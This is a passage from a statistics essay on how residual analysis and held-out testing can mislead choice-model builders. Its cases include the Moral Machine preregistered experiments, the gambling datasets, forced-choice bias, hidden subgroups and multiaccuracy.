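| | All columns | After screening |
|---|---|---|
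| Columns used as predictors | 50 | 15 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| p-value of the whole equation | 0.53 | 0.0005 |
| Predictors significant at the 5% level | 1 | 6 |

A p-value is the probability of a fit at least this good if all the predictors were useless. In the first fit, it is rightly too high to suggest a relationship. In the second, it is low enough to make a relationship between noise and noise look almost certain, because the calculation assumes that someone chose the fifteen columns before seeing the data.

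Freedman discarded predictors and residual analysis adds them, but the error is the same. It is harder to correct when a person invents the attribute, because Freedman knew there were 50 candidates, while someone who reads twenty errors and thinks of "ground floor" has passed over dozens of other properties without counting them. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) reviews this problem in psychology and machine learning, where analysts choose predictors or transform data after seeing the results, often without recognising that this is improper.

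Refitting on the whole dataset gives some protection against fitting noise, and it gives more when the new attribute covers many items. Suppose that five items from the top of the list have the attribute, each with a chance error of 17 points in the same direction, or 3.4 standard errors. If the attribute applies to 5,000 items, those five shift its estimated weight by only about 0.2 standard errors. If it applies to 30 items, they shift it by 3.1, which would pass most significance tests. Narrow attributes deserve the most suspicion, and a researcher tends to reach them in later rounds, by refining "busy road" into "busy road, ground floor, no garden" until it describes little except the bad predictions.

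### Going back to the same held-out data

The first score on held-out data is unbiased because nothing about the model depends on those data. Once a researcher keeps or drops an attribute because of that score, the next version of the model depends slightly on the held-out answers.

An extreme case shows how fast this can add up. Suppose people's answers are coin tosses, so that no rule can be right more than half the time on new data. An analyst invents rules at random and scores each one on the held-out answers. The analyst keeps every rule that scores above 50%, reverses every rule that scores below, and lets them all vote. With $k$ rules and $N$ held-out answers, the vote appears to have an accuracy of about

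$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi N}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Held-out answers | Rules tried | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 53% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 57% | 50% |
| 3,000,000 | 100 | 50.2% | 50% |

If the analyst had instead fixed 500 rules in advance and reported the best one, that rule would have scored only about 51.5% on 10,000 answers. The overfitting comes mainly from using earlier scores to build the next model, a practice statisticians call adaptive data analysis.

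Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The Reusable Holdout*. The analyst never sees the held-out data and can only query it through a program, for example to find out how accurate a rule is. The program computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a slightly random threshold, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times, but the analyst can still ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting.

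In one test, none of the 10,000 attributes was related to the label the analyst wanted to predict. The analyst kept attributes whose correlations with the label looked similar in the training and held-out data. A classifier built from 500 of them scored about 63% on an ordinary held-out set, while the protected version correctly gave a figure near 50%.

Real test sets have held up much better than this worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for a benchmark researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and those with the best scores on the old images lost the least. If reuse had caused the drop, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder. Roelofs,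 Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the scores competitors could see with their scores on hidden data in more than a hundred machine-learning contests, and found little overfitting in most of them. People trying to build a good model evidently overfit the test set far less than someone assembling random rules, partly because the attributes they try are already plausible.

Language models have introduced a more direct leak, since their training data may include the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular test, and several families of models did clearly worse on the new ones, though the leading models' scores barely dropped. When a language model proposes the missing attribute, holding out some of the answers doesn't prevent this leak, because the model's training data could include a public dataset or an article about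 its results.

The procedure described in the Moral Machine study doesn't keep the test dilemmas off the error lists. Agrawal and colleagues also repeated the split five times, so about two-thirds of the dilemmas would have been used for testing at least once. The final scores therefore don't come from completely untouched test data. But with about three million held-out answers, even the vote of random rules could gain only 0.04 points of accuracy in four tries, whereas the model gained 1.2 points in four rounds. Reusing the same answers is a much greater danger for the automated systems, some of which try more than a hundred programs or attributes on a few thousand answers.

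### What the AIC and significance tests measure

A researcher who relies on the AIC keeps a new weight if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. A useless attribute does this by chance about one time in six, however large the dataset is. The best of 100 useless attributes typically raises the log-likelihood by 3.6. The AIC therefore gives poor protection when the researcher searches many attributes and keeps the best one, although it gives fair protection against a single attribute chosen in advance.

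With millions of choices, almost anything real also passes, however trivial. Correcting a prediction from 50% to a true share of $50\% + \delta$ raises the log-likelihood by about $2\delta^2$ per answer. With $N$ answers, the gain exceeds 1 when

$$\delta > \frac{1}{\sqrt{2N}}$$

For the 15.2 million answers in the Moral Machine study, this is 0.018 percentage points, if the attribute affects every item. A significance test at the 5% level accepts any shift above about 0.025 points. The BIC, which has a heavier penalty, raises the threshold only to about 0.05 points. Agrawal and colleagues likewise criticise standard practice because it always favours the more complex model in a large enough dataset, even if the gain per answer is trivial.

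The usual tests also assume that answers are independent given the model's prediction. That assumption fails badly while the model is missing attributes that affect the answers. Suppose each of 10,000 items has 2,500 answers, and undiscovered attributes typically put the model's predictions off by 5 points. All the answers to an item share its error, so collecting more of them doesn't average it out. Sampling noise is only 1 point per item, but the test includes no other source of uncertainty. An attribute assigned to items at random will then be significant at the 5% level about 70% of the time. With 100 answers per item, the figure is 17%.

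In this example the items do differ slightly on the irrelevant attribute, but the difference won't recur in other items. Collecting more answers to the same 10,000 items only makes the difference look more certain. The researcher can avoid this by treating each item, rather than each answer, as the unit of analysis. The uncertainty then depends on how many items have the attribute and how much their errors vary. Hullman and colleagues describe a related "big data paradox", in which overconfidence grows with the size of a nonrandom sample.

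### Three predictions tested on new people

Agrawal and colleagues recognised that their model-building was exploratory and could have overfitted, so they took three effects from different rounds and tested each in a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis recorded in advance. They recruited 2,086 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and paid each 50 cents to answer 28 dilemmas. Fourteen dilemmas tested the hypotheses, nine added variety, and five were attention checks in which the car could kill everyone or no one. The researchers excluded anyone who chose to kill everyone in more than one of these checks. They planned for 1,956 people after exclusions, enough for 326 or 489 answers per dilemma and a 95% chance of detecting effects as large as those in the original data.

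In the experiment on criminals, people chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man, with every combination of lane and crossing signal. The researchers predicted that fewer people would save the criminal than the other human in all 18 comparisons. They were right every time, with differences of 9 to 24 percentage points. With the car heading for the human and no signal, for example, 68% saved the criminal and 85% saved the ordinary man.

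The result confirms that criminals get less protection against animals than other people do. It is weaker evidence for the special exception in the model. On the scale of the logistic rule, the man's advantage over the criminal averaged 1.07 in the experiment, while the two characters' own weights in the final model differ by only 0.43. The exception could explain the rest of the difference, but no hypothesis dilemma set a criminal against another human, so the participants may instead have valued criminals less in every situation.

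The experiment on ambiguous signals asked people to choose between saving a man and a woman, or a large person and an athlete. It tested the pattern behind round 4. When there was no signal, the share saving a man in the car's path fell well below the average for legal and illegal crossing, but the share saving a woman did not. The original data showed the same contrast between the large person and the athlete. In both pairs, the shortfall affected the person people were less inclined to save. The researchers predicted the shortfall in four cases and no significant difference in the other four, and all eight predictions held.

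| Person in the car's path | Saved, no signal | Average of legal and illegal crossing | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 14% | 25% | yes |
| Old man | 19% | 27% | yes |
| Large man | 15% | 27% | yes |
| Large woman | 16% | 26% | yes |
| Woman | 55% | 50% | no |
| Old woman | 55% | 50% | no |
| Male athlete | 44% | 46% | no |
| Female athlete | 47% | 42% | no |

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is motivated reasoning, in which people resolve the doubt about who was at fault in favour of the person they already want to save. The experiment shows the pattern but doesn't test that explanation.

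In the test of children's responsibility, people chose between saving a child and saving an old adult, or between the same two with an ordinary adult added to each side. In the original data, the extra adults made people less willing to save the children's side if it was crossing illegally, and otherwise made little difference. The researchers explain this with the legal idea that a child may not know that crossing illegally is wrong and so deserves less blame than an adult. They predicted a significant difference in the four comparisons with illegal crossing and none in the other eight. They count three of the first four predictions and seven of the other eight as successes.

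A prediction that a difference won't be significant is easy to satisfy. When the car was heading for a boy and there was no signal, 83% of Moral Machine answers saved the boy alone and 80% saved the boy with an adult. Those figures rest on thousands of answers, so the 3-point difference is almost certainly real, but an experiment with 489 answers per dilemma would usually miss it. Comparing the sizes of the differences is more informative. In the experiment, the difference averaged 6.5 points with illegal crossing and 2.0 points otherwise. The gap of 4.5 points has a standard error of about 1.6, so illegal crossing probably does matter, though the direction of the difference is less clear.

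### A table that contradicts the text

The preprint's supplementary tables show results in opposite directions for the original data and the experiment. The figures below are the shares saving the children's side when it is crossing illegally, with the column headings as printed.

| Child | Car heading for | Moral Machine, child alone | Moral Machine, with adult | Experiment, child alone | Experiment, with adult |
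|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | young side | 64% | 52% | 64% | 71% |
| Boy | old side | 72% | 60% | 75% | 81% |
| Girl | young side | 66% | 53% | 65% | 70% |
| Girl | old side | 72% | 61% | 73% | 81% |

On Moral Machine, adding an adult lowered the share by 11 to 13 points. In the experiment, as printed, it raised the share by 5 to 8 points, but according to the text, the effect went in the same direction as in the original data. The number of successful predictions can't show which is right, because the test counts a difference in either direction as significant, and the table lists each prediction only as "significant" or "null".

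The most likely explanation is that the experiment's two column headings are swapped. According to the text, the effect was stronger when the car was on the old adult's side. The experimental differences do average 7 points there and 6 on the other side, so the researchers seem to have read these same figures as a penalty for adding an adult. The supplement has had other labeling errors. An early version headed the results for the ordinary man "Old Man", which a later version corrected. The caption for the experiment on ambiguous signals describes the figures as shares saving the higher-valued person, but they only make sense as shares saving whoever is in the car's path.

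The sizes of the effects point the same way. These are averages over the comparisons where the researchers predicted a difference, in percentage points.

| Effect | Moral Machine | Experiment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals saved less often than other humans | 28.5 | 16.6 | 0.58 |
| Illegally crossing child saved less often with an adult | 12.0 | 6.5 if the headings are swapped, −6.5 as printed | 0.54 or −0.54 |
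| Lower-valued person saved less often than halfway, no signal | 18.3 | 10.3 | 0.56 |

With the headings swapped, all three effects shrink by nearly the same proportion. With the headings as printed, one effect keeps its expected size but reverses, mostly in the conditions where the researchers had predicted an effect.

One piece of evidence against a swap is that the printed shares for a child alone in the experiment are within 3 points of the Moral Machine shares, and swapping the headings would spoil that match. But the paid participants were generally more lenient towards illegal crossing. They saved a man crossing illegally over a dog about 15 points more often than Moral Machine visitors did, so such a close match for children would be slightly odd. With the headings swapped, the experiment's shares are higher than the Moral Machine's by 4 to 9 points for children alone and 12 to 15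 for children with an adult, which looks more like a general shift than the printed differences of about 0 and 19.

None of this proves that the headings are wrong. The same figures appear under the same headings in successive versions of the preprint, and the abstract of the published article by Agrawal and colleagues still describes all three phenomena as independently validated. *Complex, but Robust Human Moral Decisions from Moral Machine* (2024), a short post by someone who describes the research as their own, repeats that people penalise a child crossing alone less, but gives no figures. The researchers put the experiment's raw answers on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, and recounting the answers to one dilemma would settle the question.

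If the headings are right, the prediction about children failed. People in the new sample would have been more willing to save illegally crossing children when an adult was with them, significantly so in three of four cases, which contradicts the explanation that people don't blame children for crossing illegally. The original pattern would still describe the Moral Machine's visitors, since each of those shares is based on more than 3,000 answers, but it would be specific to that group or that website. A preregistered prediction should therefore include the direction of the effect, and a significant result in the opposite direction should count as a failure.

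Even on the favourable reading, the effects were only a little over half their original size. Sampling noise in the original data can't explain the drop, because each of the original shares is based on about 1,500 answers or more. The paid participants reacted less to the crossing signal, which probably explains part of the drop for children and ambiguous signals. The smaller effects also reduced the experiments' power. For the children, the chance of a significant result in each illegal-crossing comparison was closer to 60 or 70% than the planned 95%, so three significant results out of four is about what one would expect.

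The experiments rule out faulty records and chance answers as the source of the confirmed effects. They tested three effects that the researchers had found interesting among 21 contrasts and their many adjustments, mostly in the same kinds of dilemma where those effects had first appeared. The case for the remaining weights still depends on the held-out scores.

### Dividing the data before looking

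New answers to item 2 of the flats survey could not show whether people disliked the busy road or the ground floor. Only answers about other flats can show this, so a researcher should split the data by item, as Agrawal and colleagues did for fitting and testing, and also keep the test items out of the search for attributes.

1. **Divide the items into four parts**, for finding attributes, fitting weights, judging attributes and a final test. Keep near-duplicates in the same part, including mirror images with left and right exchanged. If the model has to predict new people as well as new items, keep each person's answers in one part too.
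2. **Search in the finding part only.** Fit the choice model and the reference model on the fitting part, then rank their errors on the finding items. Where items have enough answers, rank by one half of the answers and check the residuals in the other.
3. **Write the attribute down before scoring it.** The note should give an exact rule for which items have it, the expected sign of its weight, and the smallest improvement that would justify adding it.
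4. **Refit on the fitting part and compare the two models on the judging part.** Resample whole items to estimate the uncertainty. Then shuffle the attribute's values among the items many times and refit, which shows how much a useless attribute with the same coverage would gain.
5. **Log every attribute, including those rejected after a glance.** The count allows a correction for the search. If the log has 20 attributes, a simple rule is to require a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. A long log also warns that the judging part is wearing out, at which point the researcher can replace it or put it behind a program like the one Dwork and colleagues designed.
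6. **Open the final part once, after the last round.** Report the score whatever it is. If it is disappointing and the researcher wants to revise the model again, the next final test needs new data.

The fitting part has to be separate from the finding part because the errors that suggested an attribute exaggerate its effect. If the researcher uses the same answers to estimate its weight, the weight will be too large, especially for an attribute that covers few items. Once the researcher has decided which attributes to keep, they can recombine the first three parts and estimate the weights one last time before the final test.

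Splitting the data into four parts is feasible with fifteen million answers but not with the 96 answers per person in the product study. In a small study, it is better to use all the existing data to find attributes and collect new answers to test them, as Jagadish and colleagues did by recruiting 50 new participants for each experiment. New answers are also the only remedy when the language model proposing the attribute may have seen the existing answers.

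## Biases that leave no error to find

Testing a model on new answers can show that it has fitted noise. But if the same kinds of people are answering the same question about the same kinds of item, the new answers will have the same biases as the old ones. The model will then predict them well even though it is wrong about what people value, and studying its largest errors won't reveal the problem.

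### What fitting guarantees

The errors of a fitted logistic model cancel for every attribute it includes, as in the first flats example, and this happens whether or not its weights are right. The reason is that a small increase in an item's difference in value, $v_j$, changes the log-likelihood $L$ of all the answers at the rate $n_j(s_j - p_j)$. If $x_{jk}$ is the difference between the two options of item $j$ on attribute $k$, increasing the weight $w_k$ changes every $v_j$ by $x_{jk}$ times as much, so

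$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \sum_j n_j\,x_{jk}\,(s_j - p_j)$$

At the best fit, no small change to a weight can raise the likelihood, so this slope is zero for every attribute in the model. Swapping the two options doesn't change the slope, because it reverses the sign of both $x_{jk}$ and the residual. If an analyst lists every item in both orders, both quantities average zero, so a zero slope means that the residuals are uncorrelated with the attribute.

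An analyst who plots the residuals against rent and finds no pattern has therefore learned only that the software found the peak, because the plot would look the same even if the weight on rent were badly wrong.

The condition also limits what residuals can reveal about a missing attribute $z$. Suppose that $z_j = a x_j + u_j$, where $x$ is an attribute already in the model and $u$ is the part of $z$ that doesn't follow it. Then

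$$\sum_j n_j z_j(s_j-p_j) = a\sum_j n_j x_j(s_j-p_j) + \sum_j n_j u_j(s_j-p_j) = \sum_j n_j u_j(s_j-p_j)$$

The missing attribute can affect this sum only through $u$. If $u$ is zero for every item, the attribute has no effect on the sum, however much people care about it.

### When every cheap flat is noisy

Suppose that in every pair in the flats survey, the cheaper flat is on a busy road and the more expensive one is on a quiet road. In each pair, 40% of people choose the cheaper flat. The model with cheapness as its only feature fits this exactly, with a weight of $\ln(0.40/0.60) = -0.41$. Every residual is zero, but anyone who interpreted the weight literally would conclude that people dislike low rent.

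People in this example actually give cheapness a weight of +1.39 and a busy road a weight of −1.79, but the fitted weight is the sum of the two. Collecting more answers would make this estimate more precise without correcting it, and testing it on held-out pairs from the same city would not reveal the error.

Adding the right attribute, busy roads, to the formula doesn't help, because the data still determine only the sum of the weights on busy roads and low rent. Software with a small ridge penalty would split that sum evenly, giving each a weight of about −0.20, so people would still seem to dislike low rent.

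The mistake matters once someone uses the model outside the survey. A landlord relying on the model to compare two flats on the same quiet road would expect 40% of people to take the cheaper one, when 80% would. The landlord might raise the rent to make a flat more popular.

A few exceptions are enough to expose the problem. If both flats are on quiet roads in 5% of pairs, the model predicts 42% everywhere. Its residuals are −2 points for most pairs and +38 points for the exceptions, which therefore rank at the top of the list. The danger is greatest when there are no exceptions. This is often true of biases that come from how a dataset was collected, because every answer in it may come from the same website, in the same format.

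### Gambles online and in the laboratory

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) analysed 9,831 problems from the large online gambling dataset that Bourgin and colleagues had used two years earlier. Participants chose between two gambles and were paid based on one randomly selected gamble. The researchers fitted a series of increasingly flexible theories. Expected utility theory, which multiplies the subjective value of each payoff by its probability and adds the results, correctly predicted the more popular gamble in 81.4% of held-out problems. An unconstrained neural network did so in 84.8%.

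To find out what the simpler theories lacked, the researchers looked for the problems on which a classic theory and the network differed most. Many involved a dominated gamble, whose outcomes are all worse than those of the alternative. In others, people chose between a likely loss and high uncertainty. The revised model blends two ways of valuing payoffs and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the problem. For dominated gambles, it instead predicts a fixed probability, learned from the data, that people choose the worse gamble. The model reached 84.2%, almost matching the network.

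This was a success by the standards of residual analysis. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether the online choices resembled those in two laboratory datasets. The laboratory participants were students at two Israeli universities, and those in the 2015 study made 25 choices for each problem. The online participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, who made ten choices for each problem and earned $0.75 plus a bonus.

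The table gives typical errors on held-out problems in percentage points, calculated from the published squared errors. Like Bourgin and colleagues, the researchers first trained both networks on BEAST's predictions.

| Model | 2015 laboratory data | 2018 laboratory data | Online data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on 2015 laboratory data | 7.3 | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Network trained on online data | 11.7 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
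| Laboratory network with added noise | 12.0 | 12.2 | 12.4 |

Each network does best on the kind of data it was trained on. Testing on held-out online problems could not have shown this, because the held-out answers came from the same workers under the same conditions as the training answers.

The two datasets shared too few problems to compare people's choices directly, so Thomas and colleagues examined the gap between the two networks' predictions. This gap is effectively a smoothed residual, with the reference taken from another dataset. The payoffs and probabilities alone explained 12% of the variation in the gap. Adding features such as the difference in average payoff, and whether one gamble dominated the other, raised this to 58%. Where one gamble was clearly better, the online network's predictions were closer to 50% than the laboratory network's. In most problems with a dominated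 gamble, people chose the better option 84 to 100% of the time in the laboratory, compared with 62 to 97% online.

This pattern suggested that the online answers were noisier. To test the idea, the researchers altered the laboratory network's predictions with two adjustable numbers:

$$p_{\text{online}} = 0.276\times 0.5 + 0.724\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.624\,\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the laboratory network's log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$. The formula models 27.6% of people as guessing and everyone else as less consistent, so a laboratory prediction of 95% becomes 76%. This adjustment closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory and online networks in predicting the online choices.

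That is good evidence for extra noise, since two numbers account for so much. It doesn't establish that a quarter of the workers guessed, because the pooled shares would look the same if many workers sometimes wavered. The participants also differed in country, payment and number of repetitions. Thomas and colleagues add that laboratory participants often fail attention checks too, so the laboratory data aren't automatically correct.

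In a logistic choice model, multiplying the log-odds by 0.624 shrinks every weight by 38%. A researcher could conclude that people care less about money when they were only less attentive, and the residuals would not show the mistake. The fixed probability for dominated gambles may partly measure the same inattention. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with new participants on 1,000 problems, but those participants also came from an online platform.

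### A question with no equal-treatment option

The Moral Machine made every visitor choose which group would die. To test the effect of this forced choice, Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey about how to program self-driving cars. One version offered only two options, such as saving men or saving women. The other added the option of treating both equally.

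When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose to save women. When a second group could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. If the two groups had similar views, at least 85.6% of people would save women when forced to choose but would rather have the car ignore sex.

A choice model fitted to the forced choices would give being a woman a weight of $\ln(0.877/0.123)$, or 1.96. The model would fit perfectly, and the weight would look like a strong preference, even though nearly everyone may have used sex only to break a tie. The logistic rule turns agreement between people into a large difference in value, so the model can't distinguish a strong reason from a weak one that nearly everyone follows.

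*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) argues that Moral Machine participants who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when judging the dilemmas, and that if millions had done so, the age preference would have disappeared from the results. The reply also objects to the wording of the options, because the first two mentioned killing and the option to treat people equally did not.

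Bigman and Gray had anticipated the second objection. In another study, their third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. According to the reply, support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower on half of the questions with this wording. But 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex, so the wording explains little of that result. The wording matters more for the question about crossing illegally, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

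Awad and colleagues also reported unpublished data from the original website. After judging the dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of nine preferences, with equal treatment in the middle. The 585,531 users who did so again showed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, younger people and those crossing legally. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was equal treatment. Choices and sliders clearly conflicted only on social status, where people's choices favoured high-status characters but their sliders favoured equal treatment.

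Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's forced choices, so the starting position could have pulled the final answer towards those choices. The pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests, because both sets of data show that most people don't want cars to consider sex, fitness or status. They conflict mainly on age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality but most slider users favoured the young.

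The four rounds of refinement by Agrawal and colleagues could not have revealed this problem, because every answer came from the two-option format. Their preregistered experiments used the same format, so they confirmed how people choose when they must pick one of two options, which is a narrower finding than how people want a car to behave.

### Groups hidden in the average

A model can also fit pooled answers exactly while hiding what matters most to a minority. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students.

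Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of value when they see information about the grants and 20% gain 10. Showing it gains them an average of 1.2 units each, but 80% vote for the response that leaves it out. The fitted model scores the response with the information 1.39 lower than the alternative, which predicts the 80% vote exactly and leaves no residual. A chatbot trained on these scores would stop mentioning the grants.

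The paper proves that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average value, because votes record which option each person prefers but not by how much. The fitted order matches the order of average values if personal differences vary in the same way for every option and independently between options. Pell Grants break this condition because they matter a lot to some students and hardly at all to others.

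Missing comparisons can also hide a divided group. Suppose three equally large groups rank three flats A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, and two-thirds prefer B to C. If the survey includes only these two pairs, the logistic model fits both exactly and predicts that 80% will prefer A to C. Only a third actually do, which the survey would have shown if it had included that pair.

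Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result behind this example. Fitting finds the values whose predictions are closest to the true shares, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data, so a pair that nobody compared has no influence. When no set of values can match all the shares, the fitted values depend partly on which pairs the researcher chose to ask about.

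*Distributional Preference Learning* tries to detect hidden groups by estimating a range of values for each option. One version gives option $a$ an average value $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$, then predicts

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ as before. A large spread pulls predictions towards 50%. The researchers then calculate $r^2$, the fraction of all the variation in value that comes from differences between the options' averages.

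They tested this on HH-RLHF, which contains one set of annotators' choices about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. The $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without data on which set each choice came from. However, a second version of the method gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, so a single low $r^2$ is weak evidence of a mixture. The method also counts ordinary inconsistency as hidden context.

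The estimated spread is still useful for deciding how to act. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced the second version's preference for harmful answers over safe ones from 32.1% to 13.4% of test prompts, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. This scoring penalises answers on which the two objectives conflict, but doesn't identify who disagrees or why.

### A reference model trained on the same answers

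A flexible reference model inherits all these biases if it learns from the same answers. Let $h$ be the share that would choose an option under the conditions the researcher cares about, for example with attentive participants. Let $t$ again be the share that unlimited answers from the actual survey would produce, and let $c = t - h$ be the bias. The choice model's error for the researcher's purpose is

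$$p - h = (p - t) + c$$

The raw residual $s - p$ and the smoothed residual $q - p$ can both help estimate $p - t$, but neither contains $c$. If the choice model and the reference model both predict $t$ perfectly, their predictions match each other and the data, but both are wrong by $c$.

Bias in the observed choice shares is a worse problem than a reference model that happens to make the same mistakes as the choice model, because the raw residuals still show those shared mistakes. When the observed share is itself biased, a more accurate network only gets closer to the biased share.

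The Moral Machine network learned from the same inputs and answers as the choice model, so it could not reveal a fault in the question or the sample. A reference model trained on data from another source can reveal such a fault, as the laboratory network did for the gambles, but only if the two sources don't share the fault.

### Predicting a choice and endorsing it

Some biases are in the people themselves. If everyone in the flats survey wrongly believes that the cheaper rent includes heating, a model can still predict their choices perfectly by putting more weight on low rent. The mistake leaves no residual because the model is judged only against what people chose.

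Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The pooled answers might show a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people want self-driving cars to act on it. A choice model would need an attribute for race to predict those answers, and adding one would count as an improvement by the usual tests.

The residual method therefore improves a description of behaviour, but someone still has to decide which parts of it to act on. Movva and colleagues made such a decision when they overruled the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals.

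Accurate predictions don't show how people reach their choices. Suppose someone accepts any flat with at least two of three features: a balcony, a garden and a lift. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 2 describe this rule. Weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 with a threshold of 0.9 produce the same decisions, but they suggest that the balcony matters most.

Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) show in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that, for rules of this kind, a computer can efficiently find arbitrary weights that predict well. But finding a version in which each feature either counts fully or not at all is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Researchers may therefore have a good predictor long before they can extract the simple rule that people follow.

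### Residuals within subgroups

When the bias comes from pooling, calculating residuals separately for each group can reveal it. In the Pell Grant example, the model predicts that 20% of students will choose the information. Suppose all the low-income students choose it and none of the others do. The residual is then +80 points for the low-income students and −20 points for everyone else. Because low-income students make up one-fifth of the total, the residuals average to zero across all students, as the fitting condition requires.

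Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turned this check into an iterative method. A model is multiaccurate if, for every test $g$ in a chosen collection,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(x)\,(p(x)-y(x))\right] \le \alpha$$

where $p(x)$ is the prediction, $y(x)$ is the recorded outcome and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. A test can equal 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, with a matching negative version to catch errors in the other direction. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes the condition as a lack of meaningful correlation between the residuals and any function in the collection. Ordinary logistic regression achieves this on its fitting data for the attributes it includes. Multiaccuracy extends the requirement to attributes and groups outside the formula.

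In each round of this residual loop, an auditing program searches the residuals for a pattern, so no person has to name the missing attribute. The method then corrects the predictions for the strongest pattern found and repeats the audit, preferably with new data, until no pattern exceeds the tolerance.

The researchers applied it to a neural network that classified photographs of faces as male or female. The auditor used 855 photographs and received no labels for skin colour. After five rounds, the error rates on 415 other photographs had changed as follows.

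| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The photographs with the strongest signal in the first round were all of women, and in the second they were all of dark-skinned women. The auditor found a broad error and then a narrower one within it, much as Agrawal and colleagues found the preference for humans and then the exception for criminals. Errors for men rose slightly, although the method's guarantee limits how much errors can rise for any audited group.

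An audit can find a group only if its inputs carry some information about that group. Kim and colleagues got their best overall results when the audit used a description of the photographs from a separate network trained to reconstruct images. When they used an internal layer of the classifier instead, the final error for dark-skinned women was 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer. A choice model's own attributes may likewise carry little information about the people whose choices it predicts badly. A very flexible auditor will also eventually fit noise.

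The researchers could treat the photographs' labels as correct, but a preference dataset's labels are people's answers. If those answers reflect a misleading question or a shared prejudice, the model can be multiaccurate for every group and still reproduce the bias. In the city where every cheap flat is noisy, the residuals would be zero whether the pairs were grouped by road, rent or anything else.

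### Trying the model on other data

A correlation in one dataset can be absent from a second. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) measured how well models of risky choice transfer between datasets, using data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Participants had stated the certain amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery. The researchers fitted models to one group and tested them on another, then divided the error by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group.

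When trained and tested on the same group, flexible machine-learning methods usually did slightly better than economic theories. When the methods were trained on one group and tested on another, the error ratio mostly ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The random forest could therefore do much worse on new data.

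The difference nearly vanished when the researchers compared only groups that had seen the same lotteries. New lotteries evidently reduced the flexible methods' accuracy more than new people did. In residual analysis, a reference model is therefore less reliable on items unlike those it was trained on, and a simpler choice model may do better there. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) similarly concludes that building on behavioural theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful.

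Andrews and colleagues assume in their main forecasts that a new group comes from the same process as the existing ones, and 30 of their 44 groups came from one study. They got similar results when they treated each paper as a single source. But a model could pass a test on many datasets that share a fault. A model of the noisy city would do well in any other city where all the cheap flats are on busy roads, and a model of forced choices would do well on most other forced-choice surveys. When a transfer test fails, researchers still have to find out which dataset, if either, is closer to what they want to know.

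### Varying attributes separately

An experiment can create the comparisons that ordinary data lack. A researcher in the noisy city could describe invented flats and vary the rent and the road independently. The table compares the results with the biased model, whose only weight is still −0.41.

| Cheaper flat | Dearer flat | People taking the cheaper | Biased model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
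| busy road | quiet road | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| quiet road | quiet road | 80% | 40% | +40 |
| busy road | busy road | 80% | 40% | +40 |
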